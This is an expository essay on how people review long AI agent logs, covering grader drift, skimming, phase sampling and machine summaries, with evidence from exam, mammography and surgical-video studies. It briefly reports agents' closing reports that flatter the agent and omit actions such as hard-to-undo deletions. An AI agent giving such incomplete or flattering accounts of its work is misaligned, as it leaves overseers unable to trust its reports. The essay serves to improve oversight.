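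Examiners gave the same videos an average of 19.9 points when they came among the first eight performances and 18.6 when they came later, so the difference must have come from the examiners. The gap of 1.3 points is 6.2% of the scale's range, and Cohen's d (the gap divided by the standard deviation of the scores) was 0.35. That is a small effect, but nearly a quarter of all the performances in the exam were within 1.3 points of the pass mark.

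The result is tentative. Across all scores in the exam, the drop was 0.06 points for each later position, which was not statistically significant. At that rate, early and late videos, which were roughly eight positions apart, would differ by only about half a point. Differences between live students may have obscured a larger effect, or the figure from the videos may be too high.

Earlier studies of similar exams disagree about the direction of drift. In one, examiners became 8.8% more lenient over ten stations. In another, they became about 3.3% stricter between the first and last groups, and a third found no general trend. All three compared different students, so the differences could have come from the students rather than the examiners. Yeates and colleagues also looked for a contrast effect, in which examiners mark a performance down because it follows a good one. They found none, although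 earlier experiments had found a moderate effect (d of about 0.6).

Drift doesn't show whether the earlier or the later scores are wrong. Examiners may have grown tired and irritable, or they may have become more confident about failing people after seeing more of them. If they had gained confidence, the later scores could be more accurate.

University grading shows the same trend on a much larger scale. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) found that work graded later at a large public university got lower scores and ruder comments, even after controlling for the student's other grades, the assignment and the grader. Georgetown University's *unintended consequences of order of grading* puts the gap between early and late work at 3 to 4 points out of 100.

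Canvas lists students by surname, so the grading order is usually unrelated to the quality of the work. Students late in the alphabet got lower scores, but when graders worked from Z to A, students early in the alphabet did instead, which is strong evidence that the order itself matters. The surname gap was only 0.6 points, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Study finds lower grades given to students*, partly because surnames don't fully determine when graders reach a student's work. Students graded later also asked for regrades more often, which Pei and colleagues interpret as a sign that grading quality fell. This is weaker evidence, because students with lower scores have more reason to complain.

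Drift distorts comparisons between agents most when a reviewer grades all of one agent's runs before starting on another's. If the drift were as large as in the Keele videos, the first agent would gain about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which could easily decide a close comparison.

### How much of a trajectory people read

Reviewers of long trajectories probably skip much of the text. The 1,140 failed runs that Zhang and colleagues collected contain about 208 million characters, or 182,000 per run. That is about 30,000 words per run, at six characters per word including the space. Reading that many words would take two hours at 250 words a minute, an assumed speed for ordinary prose. The students who labelled the runs typically took 30 to 40 minutes per run, so they would have had to read 760 to 1,000 words a minute to read everything.

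A few enormous runs don't explain the gap, as the averages for each type of task show:

| Type of task | Average characters per run | Time to read as prose |
|---|---|---|
| Customer services | 23,000 | 15 minutes |
| Websites | 131,000 | 1.5 hours |
| Travel planning | 163,000 | 1.8 hours |
| Terminal commands | 297,000 | 3.3 hours |
| Software repair | 450,000 | 5 hours |

Only the customer-service runs were, on average, short enough to read in full in the time that students typically took.

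The two-hour figure is rough because reading speed varies within a log. Much of a log is web-page menus, file listings and repeated output, which readers can skim, but code and tables of numbers take longer to read than ordinary sentences. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured 1,243 failed web-search runs, which averaged about 65,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Tool outputs made up 49,000 of those tokens and the agent's reasoning 15,000.

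If Zhang and colleagues' runs had the same proportions, a student could have read all of the agent's reasoning in just under half an hour, with a few minutes left to check selected tool outputs. This would fit the reported times well, although the two datasets contain different kinds of tasks. The students also had machine-written summaries to help them navigate the runs.

Reading this way is often sensible. A reviewer who wants to know why an agent booked the wrong flight doesn't need to read every airline's cookie notice. But the museum agent's plan to divide the total by six seems reasonable to anyone who hasn't opened the bills, so reviewers need a rule for which tool outputs to open. Liang and colleagues told their annotators to trace the final answer back through the claims and sources behind it, then read forwards to find the first harmful decision. This method leads reviewers to the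 outputs that matter and lets them skip the rest.

Reading only one part of the run is riskier. In Liang and colleagues' data, 46% of the critical errors were in the final third of the run, but the share was 66% when the agent had ignored one of the user's requirements and 30% when it had failed to search in the right place. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the root cause came on average a quarter of the way through software-repair runs and about 60% of the way through travel-planning runs. These positions may be slightly off, because the people who identified them probably skipped parts of the runs too. Skipping different parts may also explain some of the students' disagreement.

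People don't always choose how much to skip. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, said they checked more carefully when the stakes were high and less carefully when they were short of time or trusted the AI. But their attention often moved elsewhere while the agent worked, and some accounts suggested that people hadn't noticed at the time that they were checking less. Review software could record which steps a person opened, so that later readers know whether "no error found" applies to the whole run or only part of it.

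### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Compulsory breaks are the most common remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed, and weaker than the evidence for limiting the length of the working day. Official rules prescribe a break every 20 to 30 minutes for airport baggage screeners and every 10 to 15 minutes for people who read cervical screening samples. In laboratory studies, breaks usually reduce the decline in attention. In English breast screening, though, experts recalled 4.7% of women after a break, compared with 3.2% at the end of a long session, with no clear gain in cancers found. The 2024 study recommends letting these experts choose their own breaks. Trajectory reviewers should probably choose their own too, and take them between runs, since a break in the middle of a run would make them forget earlier steps.

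Reviewing the runs in random order stops drift from consistently favouring one agent, though it doesn't prevent drift. Pei and colleagues recommend random order for grading student assignments. Each reviewer should have a different random order, so that no run comes late for everyone and the effect of drift partly averages out across the panel.

Researchers can measure reviewers' consistency by showing them some recordings a second time without telling them. Jarl, Escher and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric evaluation of a structured assessment tool for nurse anesthetists' non-technical skills*, had 16 nurses score 12 short videos and then score five of them again four weeks later. The test-retest ICCs were 0.41 to 0.68. These ICCs are for the average of the two scorings, so a single scoring would have a reliability of only about 0.26 to 0.52. A low ICC can reflect random inconsistency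 as well as drift, so to find drift, researchers should check whether the second scores are higher or lower on average.

Because each task is distinctive, reviewers may recognise a trajectory they have read before. The Keele design avoids this by giving everyone the same few recordings once, early for some and late for others. Jarl and colleagues advised their nurses to watch the videos in small batches to prevent fatigue, but they had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether this helped.

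Having a second reviewer start from the other end of a batch did not measurably improve cancer detection in a very large trial of mammogram reading. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) randomly assigned 37,688 batches to be read by two readers in either the same order or opposite orders. Opposite orders were meant to keep each reader fresh for the cases on which the other was tired. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. The 95% interval for the difference ended at 0.04 percentage points, below the 0.05-point increase the researchers had hoped for.

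The batches had a median of only 35 cases, so attention may not have fallen enough for the order to matter. In 30 of the 46 screening centres, the software also didn't hide the first reader's decision from the second, which could have weakened any benefit. The trial is therefore weak evidence about two people reading one long trajectory. Nobody seems to have tested having one person read forwards while the other traces the answer backwards, in which case they would look for different things as well as tire in different places.

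Planted errors are the most useful check because they can reveal fatigue, skimming and drift. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes using them to test people who oversee agents, and tracking whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. Airports already add images of fake weapons to real baggage scans. Planted errors may also improve attention. In laboratory baggage searches, short periods with many weapons restored people's ability to find rare ones.

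Planted errors help to identify why a reviewer's grades are unreliable. If the reviewer catches an error early in a run but misses a similar one near the end, their attention is probably falling. If they miss errors in tool outputs throughout the run but catch those in the agent's reasoning, they are probably skipping the outputs. If they give the same error a harsher score each week, their standards are drifting.

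Researchers could use the same method to run the missing experiment on trajectories, but it would take a lot of reviewer time. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of planted errors early in a run and 50% late in a run. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 385 reviews with an early error and 385 with a late one, or about 450 hours at 35 minutes per review. Planting several errors in each run would reduce the time needed, provided that finding one doesn't make reviewers more alert to the next.

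## Grading phases and clips instead of whole recordings

Reviewers who can't read a whole trajectory carefully can grade parts of it. They can score every phase separately, which saves little reading but shows where the work was good or bad. They can also score a sample of clips, as Ketel and colleagues' experts did with one clip from each phase of an operation on the esophagus. This saves reading time but can miss important parts. Scoring an edited highlight is quickest, but the grade then also depends on who edited it.

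A program can do some of the phase-by-phase scoring for coding agents. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) compares the files and functions an agent looked at, and the places it edited, with a reference solution. At each stage, it calculates how many of the necessary places the agent reached and how many of the places it reached were necessary. A developer can then see whether the agent searched in the wrong files or found the right ones and edited them badly. However, an agent that fixes the bug in a valid way that differs from the reference solution will get a low score.

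### Four-minute edits of gynaecological operations

In *Development and validation of GLVS (Generic Laparoscopic Video Scoring System)*, Khazali, Bachi and colleagues (2023) compared edited and full-length videos of the same operations. Gynaecologists on a master's course had to submit four-minute videos of their own keyhole operations for an exam, and the researchers also asked for the full recordings, which gave them 17 operations in both versions. The full recordings had a median length of 31 minutes, and the longest was an hour and 44 minutes.

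Two consultants gave every video a score out of 100 for tissue handling, coordination, speed and safety. At least three weeks later, they scored all the videos again, with the files renamed. They had to watch the edited videos from start to finish but could fast-forward through the full ones.

| Scores compared | ICC for edits | ICC for full videos |
|---|---|---|
| Both experts, first round | 0.65 | −0.24 |
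| Both experts, second round | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Each expert's average over two rounds | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| First expert, first round against second | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Second expert, first round against second | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Edits looked far better in the first round, but the second round reversed the result. The averages over both rounds still favour edits, though 17 operations are too few to rule out chance. The 0.61, for example, has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.8. Khazali and colleagues write that edits consistently gave better reliability, but their second round and their second expert's repeat scores contradict this.

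These ICCs also leave out differences in strictness. In the second round of full videos, one expert gave an average of 68 points and the other 56. The agreement version of the ICC, which counts this difference, comes to about 0.50 instead of 0.61.

The experts watched little of the full videos. The 17 recordings ran for almost ten hours, and in the first round one expert spent 139 minutes on them and the other 93, or 23% and 16% of the running time. That is about eight minutes per operation for one expert and five and a half for the other, compared with four for an edited video. Khazali and colleagues suggest that each expert may have skipped something important that the other saw. If so, the study compared how well the experts agreed after watching the same edited footage with how well they agreed after each chose which parts to watch. It didn't measure how well they would have agreed after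 watching everything.

Reviewers who skim can still agree, however. In *Toward reliable operative assessment* (Dath, Regehr and colleagues, 2004), ten surgeons fast-forwarded as they liked through videos of 29 senior trainees operating on pigs. The surgeons spent a median of 15 minutes on each operation, which cut reviewing time by 80%, and the average reliability between reviewers was still 0.74. They may have known which parts to watch because every trainee did the same two operations, whereas Khazali and colleagues' experts reviewed four types of operation filmed in different hospitals.

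A bigger problem is that the surgeons chose their own four minutes, with an exam result at stake. Both experts gave the edits higher average scores than the full videos in both rounds, by 5 to 10 points. Khazali and colleagues report that none of these four gaps was statistically significant, but for three of them they used a test for unrelated groups, even though both versions showed the same operations. A paired test is more sensitive. The published figures imply that, under a paired test, the second expert's second-round gap would be about 2.8 standard errors, which is significant.

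An agent's closing report is a self-edited highlight too, and it can flatter the agent in the same way.

### Older comparisons of edits and full performances

Scott (2000), in *Measuring operative performance after laparoscopic skills training*, had two reviewers score 22 junior trainees removing gallbladders, first live in the operating room and then from ten-minute edited recordings. Each reviewer's scores from the live operation and the edited recording correlated below 0.33 on all five criteria. The two reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.57 in the operating room and 0.28 on the edited recordings. Trainees who had practised on a simulator for two weeks improved more than the others in the live scores, but not in the scores from the edited recordings.

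The study changed two things at once, so the weak correlations could come from the editing, from the switch to video, or from both. A reviewer in the room sees the whole operation and also how much help the trainee gets.

*The surgical efficiency score* (Datta, Bann and colleagues, 2006) avoided this problem by using video for both versions. Thirty surgeons joined pieces of bowel and stitched patches onto veins in a laboratory, and three observers scored the full videos and two-minute edits. Scores for the two versions correlated at 0.58 for the bowel task and 0.61 for the vein task. These correlations are moderate, though Khazali and colleagues cite the study as evidence of poor correlation. On the bowel task, the observers' scores for the edits had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.59, so even if the full-video scores had been perfectly reliable, the expected correlation would have been no higher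 than √0.59, or 0.77.

Longer extracts may do better. Ketel and colleagues used clips that covered a bit over a third of each gullet operation, and the experts' scores for the clips correlated strongly with the scores for the full recordings.

### Whether people can tell which phase they are watching

A reviewer who sees a clip out of context may not know what the surgeon is trying to do. Mezzina, De Backer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Surgeons versus computer vision*, using robot-assisted operations to remove a kidney tumour. These operations average two hours and have 15 phases in this dataset. A hundred volunteers, from medical students to consultant urologists, read descriptions of the phases. Each then saw 17 still frames from one operation in random order, followed by the ten seconds of video leading up to each frame, and had to name the phase every time.

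| Who or what named the phase | Still frames | Ten-second snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 30.3% | 43.6% |
| Surgical trainees | 41.5% | 52.9% |
| Consultants | 41.2% | 53.2% |
| Computer models | 54.9% | 58.8% |

The consultants did far better than guessing, which would be right about 7% of the time. But they were wrong about nearly half of the snippets, even though the researchers had made the test easier by sampling around the middle of each phase and leaving out the transitions. The participants' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, and the consultants were the most confident.

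The models' lead over the consultants is less meaningful than it looks. The models had trained on the dataset's labels and could learn its conventions, whereas the volunteers had only the written descriptions. The volunteers also saw roughly equal numbers of samples from short and long phases, and the short ones were hard for everyone. The models apparently labelled whole videos, which consist mostly of long phases. A model that could use everything up to the current moment reached 61.4%.

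People do much better when they can look at the rest of the recording. In *Heidelberg Colorectal Data Set for Surgical Data Science* (2020), five surgeons labelled 300 random moments from 30 bowel operations. They were given a minute of video around each moment and could watch the whole operation if that wasn't enough. Four of the surgeons agreed with the original labels at a kappa of 0.68 to 0.79. The fifth, who had defined the phases, reached 0.83 when labelling a second time.

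The remaining disagreement is partly about definitions. De Backer, Peraire Lores and colleagues (2023), in *Surgical Phase Duration in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, compared their phase labels for 86 kidney operations with a commercial platform's. Identifying the tumour took an average of 15.6 minutes by their labels and 9.4 by the platform's, mainly because they started the phase when the surgeon first used ultrasound and the platform often started it later. But the averages for the whole period before the surgeon clamped the blood vessels were almost the same, at 76.5 and 76.3 minutes. Broad phases are evidently easier to agree on than narrow ones. Annotators in *Pixel-Wise Recognition for Holistic Surgical Scene Understanding* (2024) gave different labels to 21% of video frames when labelling phases and 37% when labelling smaller steps, and they disagreed more on longer videos.

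Some phases also overlap. In *OmniRAS* (2026), surgeons labelled gallbladder removals with a kappa of 0.81, after the researchers left out frames within four seconds of a boundary. Of the remaining disagreement, 82% involved five phases around the gallbladder's duct and artery, where surgeons do several things at once. No definition of the boundary will fix that, because no single moment separates one activity from the next.

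Published datasets can hide how common such cases are. *Artificial intelligence for phase recognition in complex laparoscopic cholecystectomy* had two surgeons label each video and excluded the 77 on which they agreed for less than 80% of frames. Those were 17% of the videos, close to the share of coding runs that Qi and colleagues excluded.

Labelling most frames correctly is also easier than finding whole phases. In *Automatic recognition of anatomical structures and surgical phases*, the best model labelled 82.8% of the frames of gullet operations correctly but scored only 31 out of 100 for finding complete phases, probably because it kept switching between labels. Its labels might be good enough for choosing clips, but reviewers using a form that scores every phase need to know where each one starts and ends.

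### Where to divide a trajectory

A trajectory is easier to divide than a video in one respect, because every step has a number, but somebody still has to decide which steps start new phases. The simplest method applies fixed rules to the tools and commands in each step. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) uses text patterns to sort the steps of coding agents into 13 types, such as reading a whole file or editing a file for the second time. The same log always gets the same labels, so test-retest reliability is perfect, but the labels can still be wrong.

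Phase labels can be wrong because one command can serve several purposes. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) notes that an agent may create a test file to reproduce a bug or to check its repair. *From Plan to Action* (2026) labels a new test as reproducing the bug if it comes before the first edit to the application, and as validation if it comes later. This rule works for a straightforward run, but if the agent edits the wrong file, gives up and starts investigating again, its new tests still count as validation, even if they are meant to reproduce the bug.

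Other methods divide the run by subgoal. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, cut recordings of computer work wherever the screen changed sharply. A language model then merged neighbouring pieces that served the same purpose, such as widening a column and adding borders to a table. People who checked the model's ratings of the resulting steps agreed with them fairly well, with a kappa of 0.64 on whether the actions fitted the stated goal and 0.78 on whether neighbouring steps were distinct. This agreement is evidence that the divisions are sensible, but it doesn't show that two people would divide a recording in the same places.

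*Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (Wei, 2026) tests boundary placement most directly. Coding agents had to announce each new theory about what was causing a problem, and each announcement started a new phase. Wei then removed the announcements from 13 runs and tried to find the 40 boundaries from the commands and their outputs. Wei placed 62 marks, which came within one step of 24 boundaries, compared with about 11.5 for the same number of random marks. More than half of Wei's marks were false alarms. A rule that started a new phase at every test run did no better than chance.

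This shows that the boundaries leave some trace in the agent's behaviour, but the result comes from a single reader. Wei knew what kind of boundary to look for, which probably helped, but didn't know the software well, which probably made the boundaries harder to find.

Where a run is divided may also matter less than expected. Wei gave a language model blocks of actions and asked which theory the agent had been working on in each. The model was right for 49.5% of blocks cut where the agent announced a theory and 43.1% of blocks of equal length, against 20.8% by chance. A developer who can't get agents to announce their theories could therefore cut the run into equal blocks and lose only part of the benefit. Even well-placed boundaries can leave long phases. The median phase had 16 messages, but one in ten had 61 or more.

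When several agents work together, their handoffs are natural boundaries, and the log usually records them. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns logs into a nested list of steps, so that a reviewer can see which steps belong to which delegated job. The tool reproduced all 235 units that people had used in an earlier annotation project. Two language models using it agreed on 91% of labels (kappa 0.82), but the tool had already separated the steps they labelled.

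Agreement drops when the categories get finer, as it does in surgery. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) had two people label 90 short passages from trajectories. Kappa was 0.81 for ten broad actions such as planning, 0.44 for 46 narrower actions and 0.27 for the finest set of 120. Three language models agreed with each other much more on the finest set, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65 on one group of runs. But kappas between the models and a person on that set were only 0.27 to 0.33, because the models mostly applied the categories in a similar way that differed from the person's.

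Two models can also disagree about where an episode begins and ends. In *BenchTrace* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the range of steps in which each serious failure happened. Two ranges counted as a match if they shared at least half of the steps they covered together. The F1 score, calculated only for failures that both models had rated as serious, was 0.51 to 0.73, depending on the task. Newer models may well do better.

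A few broad phases are probably more dependable for grading than many narrow ones. The people who set up the review should also fix the phase boundaries before anyone starts. Otherwise, two reviewers may score the "testing" phase differently because they read different steps.

### The chance of sampling the flawed phase

Suppose a run has 12 phases, and one of them contains the mistake that ruined it. If a reviewer reads k phases chosen at random, the chance that the flawed one is among them is

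chance of reading the flawed phase = k / 12

A reviewer who reads three of the 12 phases at random has a 25% chance of reading the flawed one. If they notice 60% of the mistakes they read, their chance of finding this one is 15%. To have a 90% chance of reading the flawed phase, they would have to read 11 of the 12, which saves them only one phase of reading.

Random samples are much more useful for comparing agents. A team with time to read 120 phases could read ten complete runs or three phases from each of 40 runs. Both samples give an unbiased estimate of how often an agent's phases contain mistakes. The second covers four times as many tasks, so its estimate will usually be more precise, as long as reviewers can understand a phase without reading the rest of the run.

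A reviewer who picks random moments instead of random phases will mostly see the long phases. In De Backer and colleagues' operations, freeing the kidney took about 20 minutes on average, and clamping its blood vessels took about three. A random moment is therefore about seven times as likely to show the kidney being freed as the vessels being clamped, although a mistake with the clamps can be very serious. Similarly, a command that deletes a directory may be only one of several hundred steps in an agent's trajectory.

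Reviewers who choose phases by judgement can beat these odds if they choose well. A failure that shows in the last phase often has its root cause dozens of steps earlier, so reading only the last phase can miss the cause. A better plan is to always read the phases in which the agent changed something it can't undo, and to sample from the rest. The sample also lets the team estimate how often the phases it would normally skip contain mistakes.

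A reviewer who sees only a sample of phases can't tell whether a phase is missing. *From Plan to Action* describes an agent that looked through the code and went straight to editing it, without reproducing the bug or testing the repair. Each phase it completed might look fine. *From Plan to Action* gives the run 0.5 out of 1 for following the plan, because two of the four required phases are absent. A reviewer could also see this from a list of the phases in order, which takes seconds to read.

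### Errors that span two phases

The museum run has three natural phases. The agent gets the data in steps 1 to 3, calculates the average in steps 4 to 9, and reports it in step 10. Suppose a different reviewer grades each phase.

The first reviewer sees the agent open the right file and get six rows with labels such as "Jan–Feb", and finds nothing wrong. The second sees the agent treat the six bills as monthly, divide their sum by six, fix a spelling mistake and check the arithmetic, which is also fine if the bills are monthly. The third sees a report that matches the calculation. All three phases could get full marks, although the answer is twice what it should be because each bill covers two months.

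The misreading is at step 4, but the row labels that contradict it are at step 3, in the first phase. If that phase had ended one step later, its reviewer would have seen the labels and the agent's plan together and would probably have caught the mistake. A rule that starts a new phase when the agent stops reading files and starts planning separates the labels from the plan.

Sampling is especially bad at finding errors like this, because the reviewer has to read both phases. In a run with 12 phases, the chance of that is

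chance of reading both phases = (k / 12) × ((k − 1) / 11)

| Phases read | Chance of reading one flawed phase | Chance of reading both halves of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0% |
| 3 | 25% | 5% |
| 6 | 50% | 23% |
| 9 | 75% | 55% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% |

The last row assumes that one person reads all 12 phases. If 12 people read one phase each, nobody sees both halves, even though together they read the whole run.

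Dividing a run at handoffs between agents is convenient but carries the same risk, because one agent has to rely on what another has told it. In the travel plan with the misread room prices, a reviewer who saw only the later budget check would find correct sums based on the wrong price.

Annotators looking for a root cause usually read the whole trajectory. The two annotators for *Failure as a Process* each did this because a log records every action but doesn't mark where a chain of errors begins. This was feasible because their runs averaged about 35 steps, but it is much harder with runs of several hundred steps.

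A remedy that takes less work is to give each reviewer the original evidence that their phase depends on. The person grading the museum calculation would get the six rows from the file as well as steps 4 to 9. Repeating the last few steps of the previous phase would also work here, but not if the agent had read the bills 50 steps earlier. Someone has to decide which evidence each phase needs. A machine-written summary of the earlier phase could easily replace "Jan–Feb" and the other labels with "six bills".

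Alternatively, one reviewer can skip the phase scores and trace the final answer back through the run, as Liang and colleagues' annotators did. In the museum run, that means asking where €7,200 came from, then where the six came from, and then opening the file. This reviewer would read only a few steps from each phase, so they would miss damage that didn't affect the answer, such as a deleted directory. Reviewers who grade the phases separately are more likely to notice it.

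## Factual summaries as a guide to long recordings

A reviewer with half an hour for a two-hour log has to decide what to read before knowing what the log contains. A machine-written factual summary can help by describing what the agent did and where in the log it did it, without judging whether the work was right. For the museum run, "the agent opened the bills (step 2) and divided their total by six (step 7)" is factual, while "the agent misread the bills at step 4" is a proposed verdict. But a factual summary isn't neutral, because reducing 150 steps to a page means choosing which ones to mention.

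### How a program summarises a trajectory

Zhang and colleagues built an automatic method for finding root causes that relies on summaries. It works as follows:

1. A program cuts the log into segments of at most about 32,000 characters or 80 steps, or shorter ones where there is a natural break, such as a handoff between agents. Each segment after the first also includes up to five steps from the one before, for context.
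2. A language model describes the purpose of each segment and lists the steps that seem worth examining.
3. The model combines the descriptions into an outline, grouping neighbouring segments that served the same subgoal.
4. A program checks that every step number in the descriptions and the outline exists, then fetches the original text of the listed steps.

At 182,000 characters, the average run in their dataset needs at least six segment descriptions as well as the outline.

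The step numbers let a reviewer go from a sentence in the summary to the evidence for it. But the program only checks that the cited steps exist, so it doesn't catch a false statement about a real step. Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, propose a stricter check for summaries of coding agents' work. A program would confirm that each cited step contains the text, command or file path that the summary quotes from it. They acknowledge that this still doesn't verify the conclusion the summary draws from the quotation.

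For example, "the agent received six monthly bills (step 3)" would pass the first check, since step 3 exists, and would pass the second if it quoted one of the amounts. But it is wrong, because the word "monthly" comes from the agent's own note at step 4. If the summary quoted the row labels instead of an amount, the reviewer could catch the mistake.

Estes and colleagues would rely mainly on fixed rules instead of a language model. Their program would sort the log into events such as searches, edits and test runs, and use them to answer questions reviewers often ask. Did the agent see the bug occur before it started editing? Which files did it read but not change? What did it test after its last edit, and did it write those tests itself? The same log would always produce the same summary. But like any text search, the rules would miss the museum agent's misreading.

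### The summaries behind LongRCA's labels

DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, a small language model, generated the summaries that guided the 22 students who labelled LongRCA Bench. The researchers prompted it to describe what happened without making any judgement about the root cause. They kept the summaries separate from the students' answers, which had to cite the original log.

These precautions should have limited the harm from false statements in the summaries, because a student who believed one would have struggled to find a real step to cite. They offer less protection against omissions, because a student may not open a step that the summary doesn't mention, and can't cite a step they haven't opened.

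No group of students worked without summaries, so we don't know whether the summaries made the labels more or less accurate, or how much time they saved. Students usually took 30 to 40 minutes per run with the summaries.

Reading the same summary may also have made the students agree more often, as working from a shared draft can, whether it helped two students find the right step or caused both to miss it.

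### What summary-guided selection leaves out

Zhang and colleagues' test of their automatic method gives a rough idea of how much a reader could miss by relying on summaries. They used 200 runs, 40 from each of their five sources of tasks. For each run, they checked whether the excerpts the method selected included the step a human had labeled as the root cause. For comparison, they ran the same check on an equal number of excerpts spaced evenly through the log.

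| Stage | Summary-guided excerpts | Evenly spaced excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Root-cause step is in the first selection | 51.0% | 19.5% |
| It is there after the method adds handoff records | 63.0% | 37.5% |
| It is in the evidence for the final answer | 38.5% | 25.5% |
| The final answer names it | 28.0% | 22.0% |

Handoff records are logged messages in which one agent instructs another. For each step it selects, the method adds handoff records by a fixed rule, usually choosing the nearest earlier instruction to the agent that took the step. Adding these records raised the figure for evenly spaced excerpts by 18 points and the figure for summary-guided excerpts by 12 points. Any review tool could show these messages without using a language model.

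A person who read only the summary-guided excerpts could find the root-cause step in at most 63% of the runs, because the excerpts left it out in 74 of the 200. That is much better than 37.5%, but poor for someone whose job is to find one decisive error. They might also miss the step when the excerpts included it. The excerpts contained it in 126 runs, but the method's final answer was right in only 56.

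Reviewers at work can open the rest of the log, so they could do better than this. But they would need a reason to suspect the excerpts had left something out.

The 63% may overstate how well a purely factual summary would do, because the method asked its model to pick out steps that might be related to the failure. The human labels may also have favoured the method. The students worked from summaries by a preview version of the same model, so if those summaries emphasised some steps over others, the students would have been more likely to label the steps that the model tends to pick out.

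DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a small model, though, and a stronger one might select better excerpts. Zhang and colleagues ran the full method on the same 200 runs with several models. It identified the right step in 27.0% of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3. These gains are modest, but the figures reflect both the selection of excerpts and the final judgement, so they don't show how many root-cause steps the stronger models' excerpts left out.

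### Time saved and errors missed

No published study seems to have tested the effect of a written summary alone, by giving reviewers the same logs with and without one. The closest studies compare an ordinary log or dashboard with a new display that often includes summaries among other features. Most of them test whether people can answer questions about a run, which is easier than judging whether the agent did the task correctly.

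In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered questions such as how an agent had spent its time or which files it had produced. They took 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly with a display that separated the kinds of action and showed a timeline, compared with 145 seconds and 80% on the agent's standard dashboard. Part of the accuracy gain comes from one person who scored 50% on the dashboard; the other seven averaged about 84% on it. The quiz also indicated where to find the relevant information, so it mostly tested how quickly people could look things up.

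*From Watching to Steering* (2026) gave 20 people ten extracts from coding sessions, with a multiple-choice question about each. Some questions asked where an error was or what had caused it. People answered 95% of the questions correctly with a visual display and 76% with the coding tool's own logs. Multiple choice makes finding a cause much easier than it is at work, where a reviewer doesn't start with a short list of possible causes.

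*AgentStepper* (2026) tested a debugging tool that includes a one-sentence summary of each event. Six people used the tool and six read raw logs. Median scores on questions about what an agent had done were nearly the same, at 67% with the tool and 64% with the logs. More of the tool users found the bugs in the agents' software, but the tool also tracks changes to the code, so the summaries may not be the reason.

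For *Atlas* (2026), 14 researchers reviewed research projects that an agent had carried out unattended in an average of 84 minutes. They used two displays, a tree of the agent's decisions that included the options it had rejected or postponed, and an ordinary chat log that contained the same options. The tree reduced the median workload rating from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale, and every participant preferred it for understanding the agent's decisions. The study doesn't show whether the tree saves time or helps people catch errors, because everyone had 20 minutes for each review and the study recorded participants' ratings, not whether their answers were correct.

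In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested the judgement that reviewers have to make by asking twelve people to decide whether an agent's answers to eight web-research questions were correct. Four of the answers were wrong. For half of the questions, people used an existing display with screenshots, descriptions of the agent's actions and summaries. For the other half, they used a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

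| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers that people rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

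The counts in the fourth and fifth rows follow from the published averages. People missed as many errors with the new display as with the old one, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from grading the agent's correct answers. People who missed an error were more confident with the new display. This may be partly because it put green check marks beside requirements that the agent appeared to have met, which is close to proposing a verdict.

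Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest effect on errors. But if the researchers had measured only speed or self-reported confidence, the new display would have looked like a clear improvement.

Test results could also accompany a log. In *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), 18 graduate students made 1,080 judgements about proposed changes to agents. They saw the change alone, with three raw trajectories, or with automatically generated tests and their results. They wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected fewer changes with the tests than with the trajectories. The experiment didn't include summaries, and test results resemble a verdict more than a factual summary. Still, it suggests that running a relevant check can be more useful than giving reviewers more to read.

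For surgical video, the natural equivalent of a summary is an automatic index of phases. Cizmic, Mitra and colleagues (2025) reviewed the use of AI in robot-assisted gullet removal in *Artificial intelligence for intraoperative video analysis in robotic-assisted esophagectomy* and found only four relevant studies. In one, a program divided 31 operations into nine phases and matched a surgeon's labels with 84% accuracy. None of the four tested whether reviewers worked faster or caught more errors with such an index. Errors in an index are easier to notice than errors in a written summary, because a surgeon who jumps to the wrong phase can often see that it is wrong, while a reader has to open the original step to notice a false sentence.

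### How a summary steers without giving a verdict

A summary can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' closing reports, the summaries users see most often, with the logs of 5,115 coding sessions and found that the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. That figure mostly reflects how short the reports are. The median report made four claims, while the median session had 59 actions. Because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action, a report of that length could cover only about 7% of the actions in such a session.

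Which actions a summary leaves out matters more. In the sessions Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, about one action in 300 matched a pattern for hard-to-undo commands, such as deleting a directory and everything in it. A short summary could easily omit such a command, but a program can search for these patterns and list every match. Summaries for reviewers should always include that list.

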